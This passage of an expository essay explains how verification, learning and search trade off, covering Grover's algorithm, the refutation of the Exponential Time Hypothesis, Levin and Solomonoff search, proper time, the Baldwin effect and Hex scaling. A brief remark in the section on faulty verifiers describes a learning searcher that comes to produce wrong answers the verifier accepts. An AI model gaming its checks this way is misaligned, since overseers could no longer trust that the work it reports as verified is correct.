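With four candidates, every amplitude starts at 1/2. The verifier changes the target's amplitude to −1/2, which lowers the average to 1/4. The reflection then changes the other three amplitudes to 0 and the target's to 1, so one use of the verifier finds the target with certainty.

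For large N, each early step adds about 2/√N to the target's amplitude, and about 0.79 × √N steps bring it close to 1. Further steps reduce it again. For a search space the size of the ten-dial lock's, this means about 79,000 steps instead of five billion trials. The method doesn't work on a physical padlock, because the quantum computer has to run the verifier as a circuit on a superposition.

Charles Bennett and colleagues proved in 1997 that a quantum algorithm needs at least on the order of √N steps to search a black box with N possible inputs. Grover's algorithm reaches this limit, which effectively halves the number of bits in the search, but a 100-bit search still takes about 2⁵⁰, or 10¹⁵, steps. Extra machines help less than in an ordinary search. A hundred quantum computers that each search a hundredth of the space finish only ten times sooner, because √(N/100) is √N/10.

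### Fast checking and fast finding

In most problems that people care about, the searcher can examine the rules that define success, so the problem is not a black box. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity, 2026). Checking a proposed group means looking up 44,850 pairs, which a computer does almost instantly. But three billion users form more than 10²²⁰⁰ groups of 300, and nobody knows a significantly faster method than trying them all.

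*NP* is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in *polynomial time*, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. *P* is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. P equals NP if, roughly, every problem with a fast verifier also has a fast search. Whether this is true is still an open question. Fortnow believes that P does not equal NP and doubts that he will live to see a proof, by a human or a machine. A proof would have to show that every possible efficient algorithm fails, including every neural network.

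Even a proof that P equals NP might not help in practice, because the polynomial-time algorithm could have enormous constant factors. If P equals NP, for example, Levin's universal search already finds solutions in polynomial time, but it is far too slow to use.

### Three-variable rules and the cost of trying everything

*3-SAT* is the standard example of an NP problem. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (2026) describes it using n on/off switches and a list of rules that each involve at most three switches. For example, a rule might say that if switch 2 is on, then switch 1 or switch 3 must also be on. The problem is to decide whether some setting of the switches obeys every rule. With 100 switches, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible settings.

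These rules give a lot of information about untried settings. The rule above fails only when switch 1 is off, switch 2 is on and switch 3 is off, so it eliminates an eighth of all settings. A simple algorithm picks a rule with three undecided switches, tries only the seven combinations that obey it, simplifies the other rules and repeats. In the worst case it examines about 7^(n/3), or 1.91ⁿ, possibilities instead of 2ⁿ. For 100 switches, that is about 86 times fewer.

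Researchers have found much better methods. The best proven time for a randomised algorithm was about 1.307ⁿ in August 2026, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, a web page that tracks the record. For 100 switches, an ordinary computer using the rules in this way would need about 4 × 10¹¹ steps, leaving smaller factors aside. A quantum computer running Grover's algorithm would need more, about 10¹⁵ steps, if it treated the same problem as a black box.

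All these running times are still exponential, of the form 2^(cn), with c = 0.39 for the record algorithm. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH), which states that for some fixed c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) time in the worst case. A stronger hypothesis, SETH, concerns rules that mention up to k switches. It states that as k grows, the best possible running time gets arbitrarily close to 2ⁿ, the time needed to try every combination of switch settings.

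Both hypotheses were unproven. In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow explained that computer scientists lack the tools to prove strong limits, so they rely on assumptions like SETH. He thought nobody was likely to disprove these assumptions soon.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic each found an algorithm that refutes ETH. Because SETH implies ETH, SETH is also false. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of the paper's algorithm with no human input. Both companies also produced proofs in Lean.

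An algorithm runs in 2^o(n) time if its exponent, divided by n, tends to zero as n grows. A running time of 2^(n/1000) does not qualify, because the ratio is always 1/1000. A running time of 2^√n does. Its exponent is a tenth of n when n is 100 and a thousandth of n when n is a million. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the main factor in the new running time as

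2^O(n log log n / √log n)

where O hides a constant. Here the ratio falls extremely slowly. If the hidden constant were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, the exponent would be 0.75n at 2⁶⁴ switches and still 0.5n at 2²⁵⁶.

Both algorithms count the settings that obey every rule, which also shows whether any exist. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, explains how Anthropic's version avoids going through settings one at a time. The algorithm turns the count into a very large sum of products, whose factors are stored in tables that share some variables. It then rewrites the sum as a combination of positive and negative terms that each take little computation, merges groups of tables, and applies the same procedure to the merged tables.

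Each level of this recursion squares the number of tables and, in the version Majdoddin analyses, divides the exponent by √2. If the recursion started from four tables, ten levels would involve 2²⁰⁴⁸ tables and divide the exponent by only 32. In general, the exponent is inversely proportional to the square root of the logarithm of the number of tables, which produces the √log n.

### What the result means for exhaustive search

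The refutation shows that for any fraction c, however small, a large enough 3-SAT problem can be solved in less time than it takes to try every setting of that fraction of the switches. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the faster of OpenAI's two versions is plain exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ switches and rules. That size is far beyond any physical computer, since the observable universe contains only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms.

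The proven bound for Anthropic's algorithm also beats the best earlier algorithms only on enormous inputs. For problems with as many rules as switches, Majdoddin calculated that the advantage begins at about 2³³⁸⁵⁸ rules, and improved the method to lower this threshold to about 2⁴²⁰. For 3-SAT in general, the improved threshold is still about 2^(8.6 billion) switches. Under a simplified cost model, Majdoddin showed that no algorithm built on the same kind of recursion, even with better constants, can beat the best earlier ones below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ switches.

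The result also leaves P versus NP open, because the new running time is still far above any polynomial. It doesn't speed up every NP problem either. Fortnow points out that the best algorithms still take about 2^(n/2) time for Subset Sum, which asks whether some of n given numbers add up to a target, and about 2ⁿ for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour of n cities. Translating these problems into 3-SAT creates too many switches for the result to help. If n cities became n² switches, even an exponent much smaller than n² could be larger than n.

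Researchers had used ETH and SETH to argue that hundreds of other problems are hard. Those arguments have lost their premise, though their conclusions may still be true. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes falling back on a conjecture that Stearns and Hunt made in 1990. It is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^c) time for any fixed c below 1. The new algorithms are slower than any such bound for large n, so they do not contradict the conjecture.

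Many of the limits that follow from ETH still hold, with a slightly smaller exponent, under this older, weaker conjecture, which is also unproven. For example, ETH implies that the exponent for finding a round trip that visits every point of a planar network of n points exactly once must grow at least as fast as √n. The weaker conjecture still rules out an exponent of n^0.49.

Brunner and colleagues also note that a close relative of SETH remains open. For rules of unlimited length, it is still possible that no algorithm reduces the exponent in 2ⁿ by a fixed fraction. The new algorithms work only when rule length has a fixed limit.

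### Worst cases and typical cases

These statements about 3-SAT concern the worst case, the hardest input of each size. A problem can be very hard in the worst case even if almost every input people want to solve is easy. Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) observes that good tools now exist for many practical instances of 3-SAT and the travelling salesman problem, so proving that a problem is among the hardest in NP is no longer a reason to give up on it.

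The main method in practical solvers is *conflict-driven clause learning*. The solver sets some switches, works out what the rules then force, and repeats this until it finds a solution or a contradiction. When it finds a contradiction, it identifies the choices responsible and adds a rule against repeating them, so it generalises from a single failure. For example, if turning switch 1 on and switch 7 off always leads to a contradiction, the new rule eliminates a quarter of all settings, most of which the solver has never examined. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that the algorithm that refuted ETH will never beat this method in practice.

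Random problems of the same size can vary greatly in difficulty. A random rule on three switches allows 7/8 of all settings, so a problem with n switches and m such rules has 2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ solutions on average. This average falls below one at about 5.2 rules per switch. Most large problems stop having solutions earlier, at about 4.27 rules per switch, because a few problems with very many solutions pull up the average. Nearly every large random problem has a solution well below that point, and nearly none does well above it. In both ranges, the number of rules is enough to guess almost always correctly whether a problem has a solution, but proving that a particular problem has none can still take very long.

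Engineering problems often have regularities that help a solver. Cryptographers need problems that are hard on typical inputs, which worst-case hardness alone does not guarantee. A proof that P differs from NP would therefore settle little about everyday searches. Fortnow notes that P could differ from NP even if solvers and neural networks work well on the problems people care about. Researchers have to run a solver on those problems to learn how long it takes.

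## Theorems on how learning shortens search

A trial may reveal only whether a candidate succeeds, or it may show how good the candidate is or which changes would improve it. A searcher who has solved similar problems may also know where to look from the start. Several theorems quantify how much each kind of knowledge can shorten a search.

### Scores and gradients

Suppose a candidate is a setting of n smoothly turning dials, and each trial returns a score that changes only slightly when a dial turns slightly. From any one setting, a small step raises the score fastest in one direction, called the *gradient*, and barely changes it in the n − 1 directions perpendicular to that.

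When a search has many parameters, a step in a random direction is mostly perpendicular to the gradient, the direction of steepest ascent. If there are n parameters and the step has length 1, the squares of its components along n perpendicular directions add up to 1. The uphill component therefore has an average square of 1/n and a typical size of 1/√n. With 10,000 parameters, a random step typically gains or loses about 1% as much height as a step of the same length along the gradient.

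Curvature increases the gradient's advantage over a random direction. Suppose a step of length s also loses s²/2 in height because the hill curves downwards. Along a gradient with slope g, the best step has length g and gains g²/2. In a random direction the slope is only about g/√n, so the best step is shorter and gains about g²/(2n). The random step therefore gains about 1/n as much as the gradient step. For n = 10,000, that is a ten-thousandth, compared with a hundredth without curvature.

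A method that sees only scores cannot avoid this factor of n in general, even if it uses randomness and chooses each trial based on all earlier scores. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds for Randomized Algorithms in Exact Value Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization*. They considered the search for the lowest point on a ball of a function that has limited slope and is convex, which rules out separate local valleys. Gradient methods need on the order of 1/ε² steps to get within an error of ε. For the hardest such functions, a method that sees only scores needs about n/ε² trials, up to a logarithmic factor, as long as n is larger than 1/ε². With 10,000 dimensions and an error of 0.1, that is about a hundred steps for gradient methods and about a million trials for score-only methods, ignoring constants.

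For a neural network, a procedure called backpropagation computes the whole gradient using a few times as much computation as it takes to calculate one score. This is a major reason developers can train networks with billions of parameters, or adjustable numbers.

The number of parameters can still overstate the difficulty. *Evolution strategies* train a network without gradients. A program makes copies of the network, adds random noise to every parameter of each copy and scores the copies. It then moves the original towards the copies that scored above average and away from the rest. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) used this method to train a language model with 7 billion parameters on small Sudoku puzzles, with only 30 copies per step. By their calculation, each step moved the model about 15,000 units sideways for every unit towards a higher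 score. For much of the training, every copy scored worse than the original, yet the original kept improving.

Dailey and colleagues explain this by the geometry of high dimensions. All 30 random changes have almost exactly the same length, so curvature lowers their scores by similar amounts, and the remaining differences in score show which changes point uphill. Averaging the copies keeps the uphill part and shrinks the sideways part by a factor of √30. The remaining sideways movement lowers the score by an amount that depends on the sum of the curvatures in all directions. This loss is evidently small here, which suggests that most of the 7 billion directions are nearly flat.

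A searcher may also learn which directions are worth trying. *Zero-Order Optimization for LLM Fine-Tuning via Learnable Direction Sampling* (2026) describes a method that adjusts the distribution it draws directions from, and proves a bound on its progress that does not explicitly depend on the number of dimensions. But the proof assumes that the distribution starts out aligned with the gradient, so it shows how a searcher can exploit a good direction but not how many trials it takes to find one.

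### How many examples a rule needs

Past trials can also teach a rule that predicts which candidates will succeed. In 1987 Anselm Blumer and colleagues published a simple bound on the number of examples this takes. Suppose the searcher considers a finite set H of possible rules, or *hypotheses*, one of which is correct, and sees m examples drawn at random. If

m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ))

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis that fits all the examples is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new cases drawn in the same way. Here |H| is the number of hypotheses.

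A hypothesis that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of cases fits one random example with probability below 1 − ε. It fits all m examples with probability below (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such hypotheses, so the chance that at least one of them fits all the examples is below |H| × e^(−εm). Requiring |H| × e^(−εm) to be at most δ and solving for m proves the bound.

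With 2⁴⁰ hypotheses (about a trillion), 5% error and 99% confidence, the bound is 20 × (27.7 + 4.6), or about 650 examples. Doubling the number of hypotheses adds only about 14 examples.

However, the bound covers only the amount of data needed, not the computation. A hypothesis that fits all 650 examples is probably good, but the learner still has to find one. Testing a trillion hypotheses at a million a second takes about 13 days. With 2¹⁰⁰ hypotheses, the bound rises only to about 1,480 examples, but testing them all at the same speed would take 4 × 10¹⁶ years.

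Whether a shortcut exists depends on the form of the hypotheses. Suppose a lamp has 100 switches and lights when an odd number of the switches in a secret subset are on. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible subsets, but each example gives a linear equation, and a computer can solve the equations by elimination in about a million steps. If a tenth of the examples have the wrong label, elimination fails because it combines the errors. Some encryption schemes rely on the assumption that large versions of this noisy problem have no fast solution, even with enough data to identify the subset.

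When targets are rare, a searcher can have a low error rate without having learned to recognise them. If one candidate in a million succeeds, the rule "nothing ever succeeds" is wrong only once in a million cases, far below an error of 5%. Ruling it out requires ε below one in a million, which raises the bound for 2⁴⁰ hypotheses to more than 32 million random examples. To manage with fewer, a searcher needs more informative examples, such as scored near misses or solutions that other people have already found.

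### Levin's universal search

In 1973, the computer scientist Leonid Levin described a search method that needs no examples. It runs every possible program at once, giving each program of ℓ bits a fraction 2^(−ℓ) of the total computing time. The verifier checks each candidate that a program outputs, and the search ends at the first success.

Suppose program A solves the problem in T_A steps and is ℓ(A) bits long. By the time the whole search has used 2^ℓ(A) × T_A steps, A has had the T_A steps it needs. In the form that Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, give it, the bound on the total time T_U is

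T_U ≤ 2^ℓ(A) × T_A

apart from the overhead of running many programs together. The time shares add up to no more than 1 provided that no program is the beginning of another, which also lets the computer tell where each program ends.

Nobody has to know A in advance. The bound holds for every program that solves the problem, so the program with the smallest product gives the tightest bound. A program that runs 100 times faster but is ten bits longer gives a worse bound, because the ten extra bits multiply the bound by 1,024.

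The factor 2^ℓ(A) does not grow with the size of the problem, so in theory universal search is as fast as any specialised method up to a constant factor. But that constant is usually enormous. If A is 40 bits long and takes a million steps, the bound is about 10¹⁸ steps, or 35 years at a billion steps a second. Forty bits is only five characters of ordinary text, which is very short for a program. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* notes that this large factor limits the method's usefulness, and that the method works well only if the verifier is fast.

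### Solomonoff's learning from earlier problems

Ray Solomonoff, a founder of algorithmic information theory, proposed how experience could reduce the constant. His proposal appears in *The Application of Algorithmic Probability to Problems in Artificial Intelligence*, written in the mid-1980s and put online in 2013.

Suppose a gambling house offers bets that all have the same prize but differ in price and in their chance of winning. To spend as little as possible on average before winning, a gambler should take the bets in descending order of chance per dollar. For example, one bet might cost $1 and win 10% of the time, and another might cost $6 and win 30% of the time. Starting with the cheap bet costs 1 + 0.9 × 6 = $6.40 on average, while starting with the expensive one costs 6 + 0.7 × 1 = $6.70. In a search, time replaces money, so the best order is from lowest to highest t/p, where t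 is the time needed to generate and test a candidate and p is the probability that it solves the problem.

The searcher may not know the times beforehand, so Solomonoff's procedure sets a limit, tests every candidate whose t/p falls below it, and doubles the limit if none succeeds. Solomonoff puts the total time to find a solution below 2t/p. Adding up the rounds gives a worst case of 4t/p, but a factor of two is trivial compared with 1/p. If p is 2^(−ℓ), the bound is again Levin's, with a small constant.

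Learning reduces the search time by raising p. Solomonoff's example is a system that must learn what arithmetic signs mean from lines such as "35, 41, +: 76". It builds short programs from seven symbols, three for the items before the colon and four for arithmetic operations. At first all seven symbols are equally likely, so the correct program "first number, second number, add" has a probability of 1/343. After many examples, the system has learned that correct programs almost always start with the same two symbols and that the sign in the question predicts the third. The probability of the correct program then approaches 1, and little search is needed.

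The same principle can halve a solver's length. Suppose programs are built from a set of 32 elementary operations, so that each operation takes five bits, and the solver is eight operations long. After solving many problems, the system stores 512 useful four-operation sequences, each under its own name. Every item in a program now starts with one bit that marks it as a name or an elementary operation, followed by nine bits for a name or five for an operation. If the solver consists of two stored sequences, its length falls from 40 bits to 20. Universal search then needs at most about 10¹² steps instead of 10¹⁸, which takes 17 minutes instead of 35 years.

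Storing sequences slows the search for solvers that don't use them. A solver that consists of eight elementary operations and contains none of the stored sequences grows from 40 bits to 48, so finding it can take 256 times longer. The probabilities of all programs cannot add up to more than 1, so making some programs more likely makes others less likely. As with the no free lunch theorem, the searcher gains overall only if new problems resemble the old ones.

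Solomonoff planned to alternate between solving problems and *compression*, which means finding a shorter joint description of the old knowledge and the new solution. Compression is also a search, and he planned to spend about as much time on it as on solving the problem. He wrote at the time that "very little has been programmed". *Bias-Optimal Incremental Problem Solving* (2002) reported a working system that stores successful code and reuses it. After learning simpler tasks involving a small formal language, the system found a program that solves the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, for any number of disks.

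### Searching a tree with learned probabilities

Many searches build a candidate step by step, such as a sequence of moves in a game or the steps of a proof. The possibilities form a tree, and a *policy*, which can be learned, assigns a probability to each next step. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, as with the tokens of an answer.

Always extending the most probable path can fail. Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues (2018), in *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees*, give the example of a tree that divides into two halves, each with probability 1/2. In one half, every point allows only one move, so the path continues forever and its probability stays at 1/2. The search keeps following that path and never reaches a solution in the other half with probability 1/4. Their algorithm, *Levin tree search*, examines points in increasing order of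 d/π, where d is the number of points on the path so far and π is the path's probability. A path therefore loses priority as it gets longer, even if each step is certain.

If c is the smallest value of d/π for any solution, the algorithm examines at most c points before it finds one. The proof has three steps:

1. Along any path, d rises and π never rises, so d/π only increases. The algorithm therefore reaches the solution with value c before it examines any point with a higher value.
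2. Consider the tree of points examined so far. At each of its tips, d/π is at most c, so d is at most c × π.
3. Every examined point lies on the path to some tip, so the number of points is at most the sum of d over all tips. This is at most c times the sum of π over the tips, which cannot exceed 1.

*Levin Tree Search with Context Models* (2023) compares probability to a litre of water poured at the root of the tree. The water splits at every branch, however unevenly, so the leaves together never hold more than a litre.

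Suppose each position allows four moves, and nine correct moves lead to the only solution, so the path has ten points. A policy that gives every move the same probability gives the path a probability of 4⁻⁹, and the bound is about 2.6 million. A policy that gives each correct move a probability of 0.9 gives the path a probability of 0.39, and the bound is 25. This bound holds even if the policy's probabilities are inaccurate on every other path.

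Random sampling can be better than Levin tree search when many paths lead to success. The bound for Levin tree search depends on a single solution, so if there are 1,000 solutions, each with a probability of one in a million, the bound is a million times the path length. Sampling whole paths succeeds about once in a thousand attempts, so it needs only about a thousand times the path length. However, each attempt needs a length limit, and sampling can't succeed if the limit is too short. Orseau and colleagues vary the limit in the pattern 1, 2, 1, 4, 1, 2, 1, 8 and so on, which adds a logarithmic factor to the bound.

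They tested both algorithms on 1,000 levels of Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a warehouse. With a policy from a trained neural network, the algorithms were competitive with a leading general-purpose planner, and Levin tree search did especially well. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) applies Levin tree search to language models. Each point in the tree is a partial chain of reasoning, and the probabilities of possible next thoughts serve as the policy.

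### Proper time

The speed of a system that makes random choices is hard to measure, because a lucky guess can make a successful run short. Achille and Soatto illustrate this with a function that is easy to compute but nobody can invert except by trying inputs. The task is to find the n-bit input that produces a given output. One program tries all 2ⁿ inputs in turn. Another guesses the first k bits at random and then tries every way of completing them. When the guess is right, the program needs at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ steps, but this happens on average in only one of every 2ᵏ runs.

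With n = 30 and k = 10, a successful run takes about a million steps instead of a billion, but only one run in 1,024 succeeds. Anyone who timed only the successful runs would wrongly conclude that guessing made the search a thousand times faster.

Achille and Soatto therefore define *proper time* as the smallest value, across all successful runs, of a run's length divided by its probability. In the example it is 2ⁿ for every k. The same ratio appears in the bound for Levin tree search, so a deterministic computer that can look up the system's probabilities needs at most about twice the proper time to find the solution.

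Average running time would be a poor substitute for proper time. Suppose a system finishes in ten steps 99% of the time and otherwise runs forever. Its average running time is infinite, but its proper time is 10.1 steps, because a searcher can abandon a run that takes too long. Achille and Soatto conclude that a language model alone is not an optimal solver. It needs a surrounding procedure that divides time among several attempts.

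### Information as speed

Training on a dataset D changes the probability of a successful run h from p(h) to p(h|D). The length of the run cancels when one divides the old proper time by the new one, so

log₂(speed-up) = log₂ p(h|D) − log₂ p(h)

The right-hand side is the number of bits by which training shortens the code for the solution. Shortening the solver's code from 40 bits to 20 makes the search about a million times faster. A hint in a prompt works the same way. If training misleads the system, p(h|D) is lower than p(h) and the search becomes slower.

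Achille and Soatto acknowledge that this result is simple algebra once proper time is in place. They go further by replacing the model's own code lengths with algorithmic complexity, the shortest-program length that Chollet's definition also uses. Writing C for this length, the best possible speed-up satisfies

log₂(speed-up) = C(h) − C(h|D)

where C(h|D) is the length of the shortest program that produces the solution when the data are available as input. The difference is the *algorithmic information* that the data and the solution share. If knowing the data removes 30 bits from the shortest description of the solution, the best possible speed-up is 2³⁰, or about a billion.

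"Best possible" here compares two ideal searchers, one with the data and one without. A real model can gain more if it starts with a poor code. Suppose the shortest description of a solution is 40 bits without the data and 20 with it, but an untrained model gives the solution a 100-bit code. If training shortens that code to 20 bits, the model gains 80 bits, although the data and the solution share only 20 bits of information. The other 60 come from correcting the model's poor initial code.

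### How much a source can teach

The speed-up also has a ceiling. Suppose some process q generates both the training data and the new task, each independently of the other. The data can then help only by revealing something about q, so, apart from rare coincidences, they cannot save more bits than it takes to describe q:

log₂(speed-up) ≤ C(q)

(One statement of this theorem in the paper has an equals sign, but the derivation supports only an upper limit.)

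A factory that sets every ten-dial lock at random has a very short description, but seeing a million of its combinations doesn't help a thief guess the next one. If the factory instead picks from a fixed list of 1,000 random combinations, describing the process takes about 33,000 bits. A thief who has seen the whole list can open the next lock in at most 1,000 trials instead of ten billion, a gain of about 23 bits.

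Achille and Soatto conclude that learning helps most when the source of the data is complex, which reverses the usual advice to prefer simple explanations. The lock factory supports a weaker conclusion, that a simple source limits how much there is to learn but a complex source doesn't guarantee a large gain. The thief gains 23 bits, far below the ceiling of 33,000, and no thief could gain more than 33 because a combination is only 33 bits long.

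For human text, Achille and Soatto see no fixed ceiling. They rely on *Hilberg's law*, an empirical regularity according to which the information shared by two successive stretches of n tokens grows in proportion to n^β, with β about 0.8 for natural language. If a generalised version of the law holds for reasoning, training on n tokens speeds up the search for a solution of T tokens by about

T^β − βT/n^(1−β)

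bits, so long solutions gain the most. The paper suggests that about 100,000 training tokens would be enough for solutions of 10,000 tokens, but this does not follow from the formula. With β = 0.8 and a constant of 1, the greatest possible gain is about 1,585 bits, and 100,000 tokens provide only about half of it. Coming within one bit of the maximum would take about 10²⁰ tokens.

### Success without learning

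A system with a verifier and unlimited time has no need to learn, because it can try every candidate until one passes. Achille and Soatto give the example of chess, where searching all possible continuations would find the best move without any training. Training is useful in chess because that search would take too long.

The amount a system has to learn depends on its time budget. If a search has a proper time of 2⁶⁰ steps without learning, the system must gain at least 20 bits from data when the budget is 2⁴⁰ steps, but none when it is 2⁶⁰. Achille and Soatto call systems that succeed by brute force *savants*, and suggest that as models and budgets grow, models could eventually start to learn less. They recommend subtracting a time penalty from the reward during training.

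The curve showing information rising and then falling is an illustration and is not based on measurements. The theorem shows that an unlimited searcher can earn full reward without learning, but this does not mean that a model trained with a larger budget would learn less. Brute force is far from feasible for most text, but it can find short answers. A system that can consult the verifier finds any three-digit number in at most 1,000 trials, so its success on such a question is weak evidence that it has learned anything.

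### When the assumptions fail

These results depend on a perfect verifier, which is why Achille and Soatto describe their setting as "admittedly narrow". Suppose one candidate in a million is correct, and the verifier accepts every correct candidate but also one incorrect candidate in 10,000. Blind search then finds an accepted candidate after about 10,000 trials, but that candidate is wrong 99% of the time. Running more trials produces more accepted candidates without changing the share that are wrong. If learning raises the hit rate to one in a thousand and the verifier's error rate stays the same, about 91% of accepted candidates are correct. So when the verifier is faulty, learning makes search more accurate as well as faster.

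However, the verifier's error rate may not stay the same. A searcher that learns from the verifier's decisions can learn to produce wrong answers that the verifier accepts. Universal search has a similar weakness even without learning, because a short program that produces a wrong but accepted answer may finish before a longer program that solves the problem.

Algorithmic complexity is also uncomputable. No program can find the length of the shortest description of every string, so nobody can calculate the best possible speed-up in general. Solomonoff pointed out that however long someone has looked for a pattern in a sequence, another ten minutes might reveal one. For a language model, once a solution is known, we can easily measure the speed-up from training by comparing the probability the model gives that solution before and after. If training raises the probability of each of 100 tokens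 from 0.5 to 0.9, the gain is 85 bits. This is the speed-up for one wording. Measuring *coverage*, the probability a model gives to correct answers, requires adding up the probabilities of all correct wordings.

Even where data and solution share a lot of information, a learner may be unable to extract it. Suppose a file contains a random 1,000-bit key in scrambled form, together with the program that scrambled it, and each key has a different scrambled form. A very short program can recover the key by scrambling every possible key until the result matches. In the algorithmic sense, the file therefore contains almost all of the key's 1,000 bits, and by the theorem the speed-up should be nearly 2¹⁰⁰⁰. But if the scrambling is hard to reverse, extracting those bits takes as long as the search they were supposed to replace. Proper time leaves out the time spent on extraction because it assumes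 that the searcher can look up the probabilities instantly.

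## Experiments that trade learning against search

The theorems give the search time that a given amount of knowledge saves, but only experiments can show how much knowledge a system gains from training. Researchers have measured this in simulated evolution, board games and neural networks by varying the amount of learning while holding the search fixed, or the other way round.

### Hinton and Nowlan's simulated evolution

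*How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) simulates organisms whose brains have 20 possible connections. Only one of the 2²⁰ (about a million) ways of setting the connections is useful, and the rest are equally useless. Each connection has its own gene, which can be 1 (present), 0 (absent) or ? (a switch that the organism sets by trial and error during its life). If the useful setting has all 20 connections present, an organism with even one 0 can never succeed.

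The population has 1,000 organisms. At the start, a quarter of the genes are 1, a quarter are 0 and half are ?. Each organism gets up to 1,000 learning trials. On each trial it sets all its switches at random, and it stops when it finds the useful setting. The sooner it succeeds, the more likely it is to become a parent. An organism that never succeeds has a weight of 1 in the choice of parents, and one born with the useful setting has a weight of 20. Offspring inherit a mixture of their parents' genes but nothing their parents learned.

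Without ? genes, every organism has a weight of 1 unless it has all 20 genes right, so evolution gets no sign that it is close. Learning turns this isolated target into a slope. For an organism with no 0s, the formula for the weights gives:

| Switches left to learning | Chance of success in 1,000 trials | Average weight as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1% | 1.01 |
| 15 | 3% | 1.3 |
| 10 | 62% | 7.9 |
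| 5 | almost 100% | 19.4 |
| 0 | 100% | 20 |

Belew (1990), in *Evolution, Learning, and Culture*, repeated the simulation and described how the population climbs this slope:

1. A few organisms without 0s find the useful setting. Most of their partners carry 0s, so most of their offspring fail, but 1s and ?s slowly become more common.
2. Eventually two successful organisms mate and have offspring without any 0s. Such families spread, and the 0s disappear within a few generations.
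3. Organisms with fewer switches left to learning succeed sooner, so 1s begin to replace ?s.
4. The pressure fades, because going from five switches to none raises an organism's weight by only 3%. In Belew's runs, about 30% of the genes were still ? after 500 generations.

Biologists call this the *Baldwin effect*, after James Mark Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896. An organism does not pass on what it learns through its genes, but learning changes which genes natural selection favours.

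Hinton and Nowlan pointed out that evolution succeeded after producing far fewer than a million organisms. The result is less impressive when learning trials are counted, because a thousand organisms with a thousand trials each can make a million trials per generation, about as many as blind search needs on average. In the first generation, those trials are no better than blind guesses. Each connection is right half the time, because its gene is 1 with probability 1/4 and is a switch that happens to be set correctly with probability 1/2 × 1/2. A million such trials hit the target 0.95 times on average, so Belew's estimate of about two successful organisms per generation is too high for the first generation. At first, learning doesn't reduce the number of trials needed, but a learning trial is much faster and takes much less energy than producing a new organism.

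### Could evolution have managed without learning?

Hinton and Nowlan reported that evolution without learning never solved the problem. They argued that even if a winning organism appeared by luck, mating would break up its combination of genes. Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2014), in *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution*, showed that this argument is wrong. In a population of 1,000, a winner's high weight gives it about 39 matings. About one in 19 passes on the whole combination, so the winner leaves about two winning offspring. The number of winners then grows exponentially.

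The winning combination took over the whole population within 150 generations in 14 of 100 runs without learning. In larger populations it did so almost every time. With 100,000 organisms, this took 28 generations on average, close to the time that 1,000 learning organisms need. Santos and colleagues conclude that one extra organism is worth about ten learning trials here. Learning is then still more efficient if producing an organism takes more resources than ten trials, which seems likely for most animals.

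The original result also depends on well-chosen numbers. A learner has ten switches on average, which gives 1,024 possible combinations, and it gets 1,000 trials. If the number of genes rises from 20 to 30 and the number of trials stays the same, even an arbitrarily large population of learners needs more than 1,000 generations.

Learning speeds up only some kinds of evolution. Hinton and Nowlan noted that it matters only in spaces that are hard to search without it. *The Baldwin effect under multi-peaked fitness landscapes* (2012) cites a model in which flexibility during life speeds up evolution towards a sharp fitness peak but slows it on a smooth, bell-shaped one. A smooth slope already guides evolution towards the peak, and learning partly hides the differences between good and bad genes.

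Cooperation, like learning, can create the slope by making an incomplete set of correct genes useful. In *Cooperation as well as learning*, Houghton (2024) removed the ? genes and put organisms into random groups of four. A group succeeded if, for each of the 20 genes, at least one member had a 1. The average number of correct genes rose quickly from 6 to 16 and then slowly towards 20.

### Training and search in Hex

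In Hex, two players take turns claiming cells on a board of hexagons, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. Andy Jones used AlphaZero, a method in which a neural network learns from games against itself, to train Hex programs in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021). The network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a tree search uses both to look ahead.

This design separates learning from search. According to *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022), which reanalysed the data, the tree search always used 64 nodes (positions examined) per move during training. The search size varied only during play, so any change in a given network's strength came from search alone.

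Jones found that a program given ten times as much training could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search, down to a minimum of one position per move. A program that examines 225 positions per move would therefore be about as strong as one that examines only one but has had 100 times as much training.

This exchange rate implies a rule for dividing computation between training and search. If T is the computation spent on training and S is the computation spent on each move, programs of equal strength have the same value of T^1.18 × S. A program that will play N moves in its lifetime uses T + N × S in total, and for a given strength this total is lowest when T is 1.18 times N × S. Training should therefore take slightly more than half the total, however many moves the program will play. A program that will play millions of games should have much more training, and search less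 on each move, than one built for a single game.

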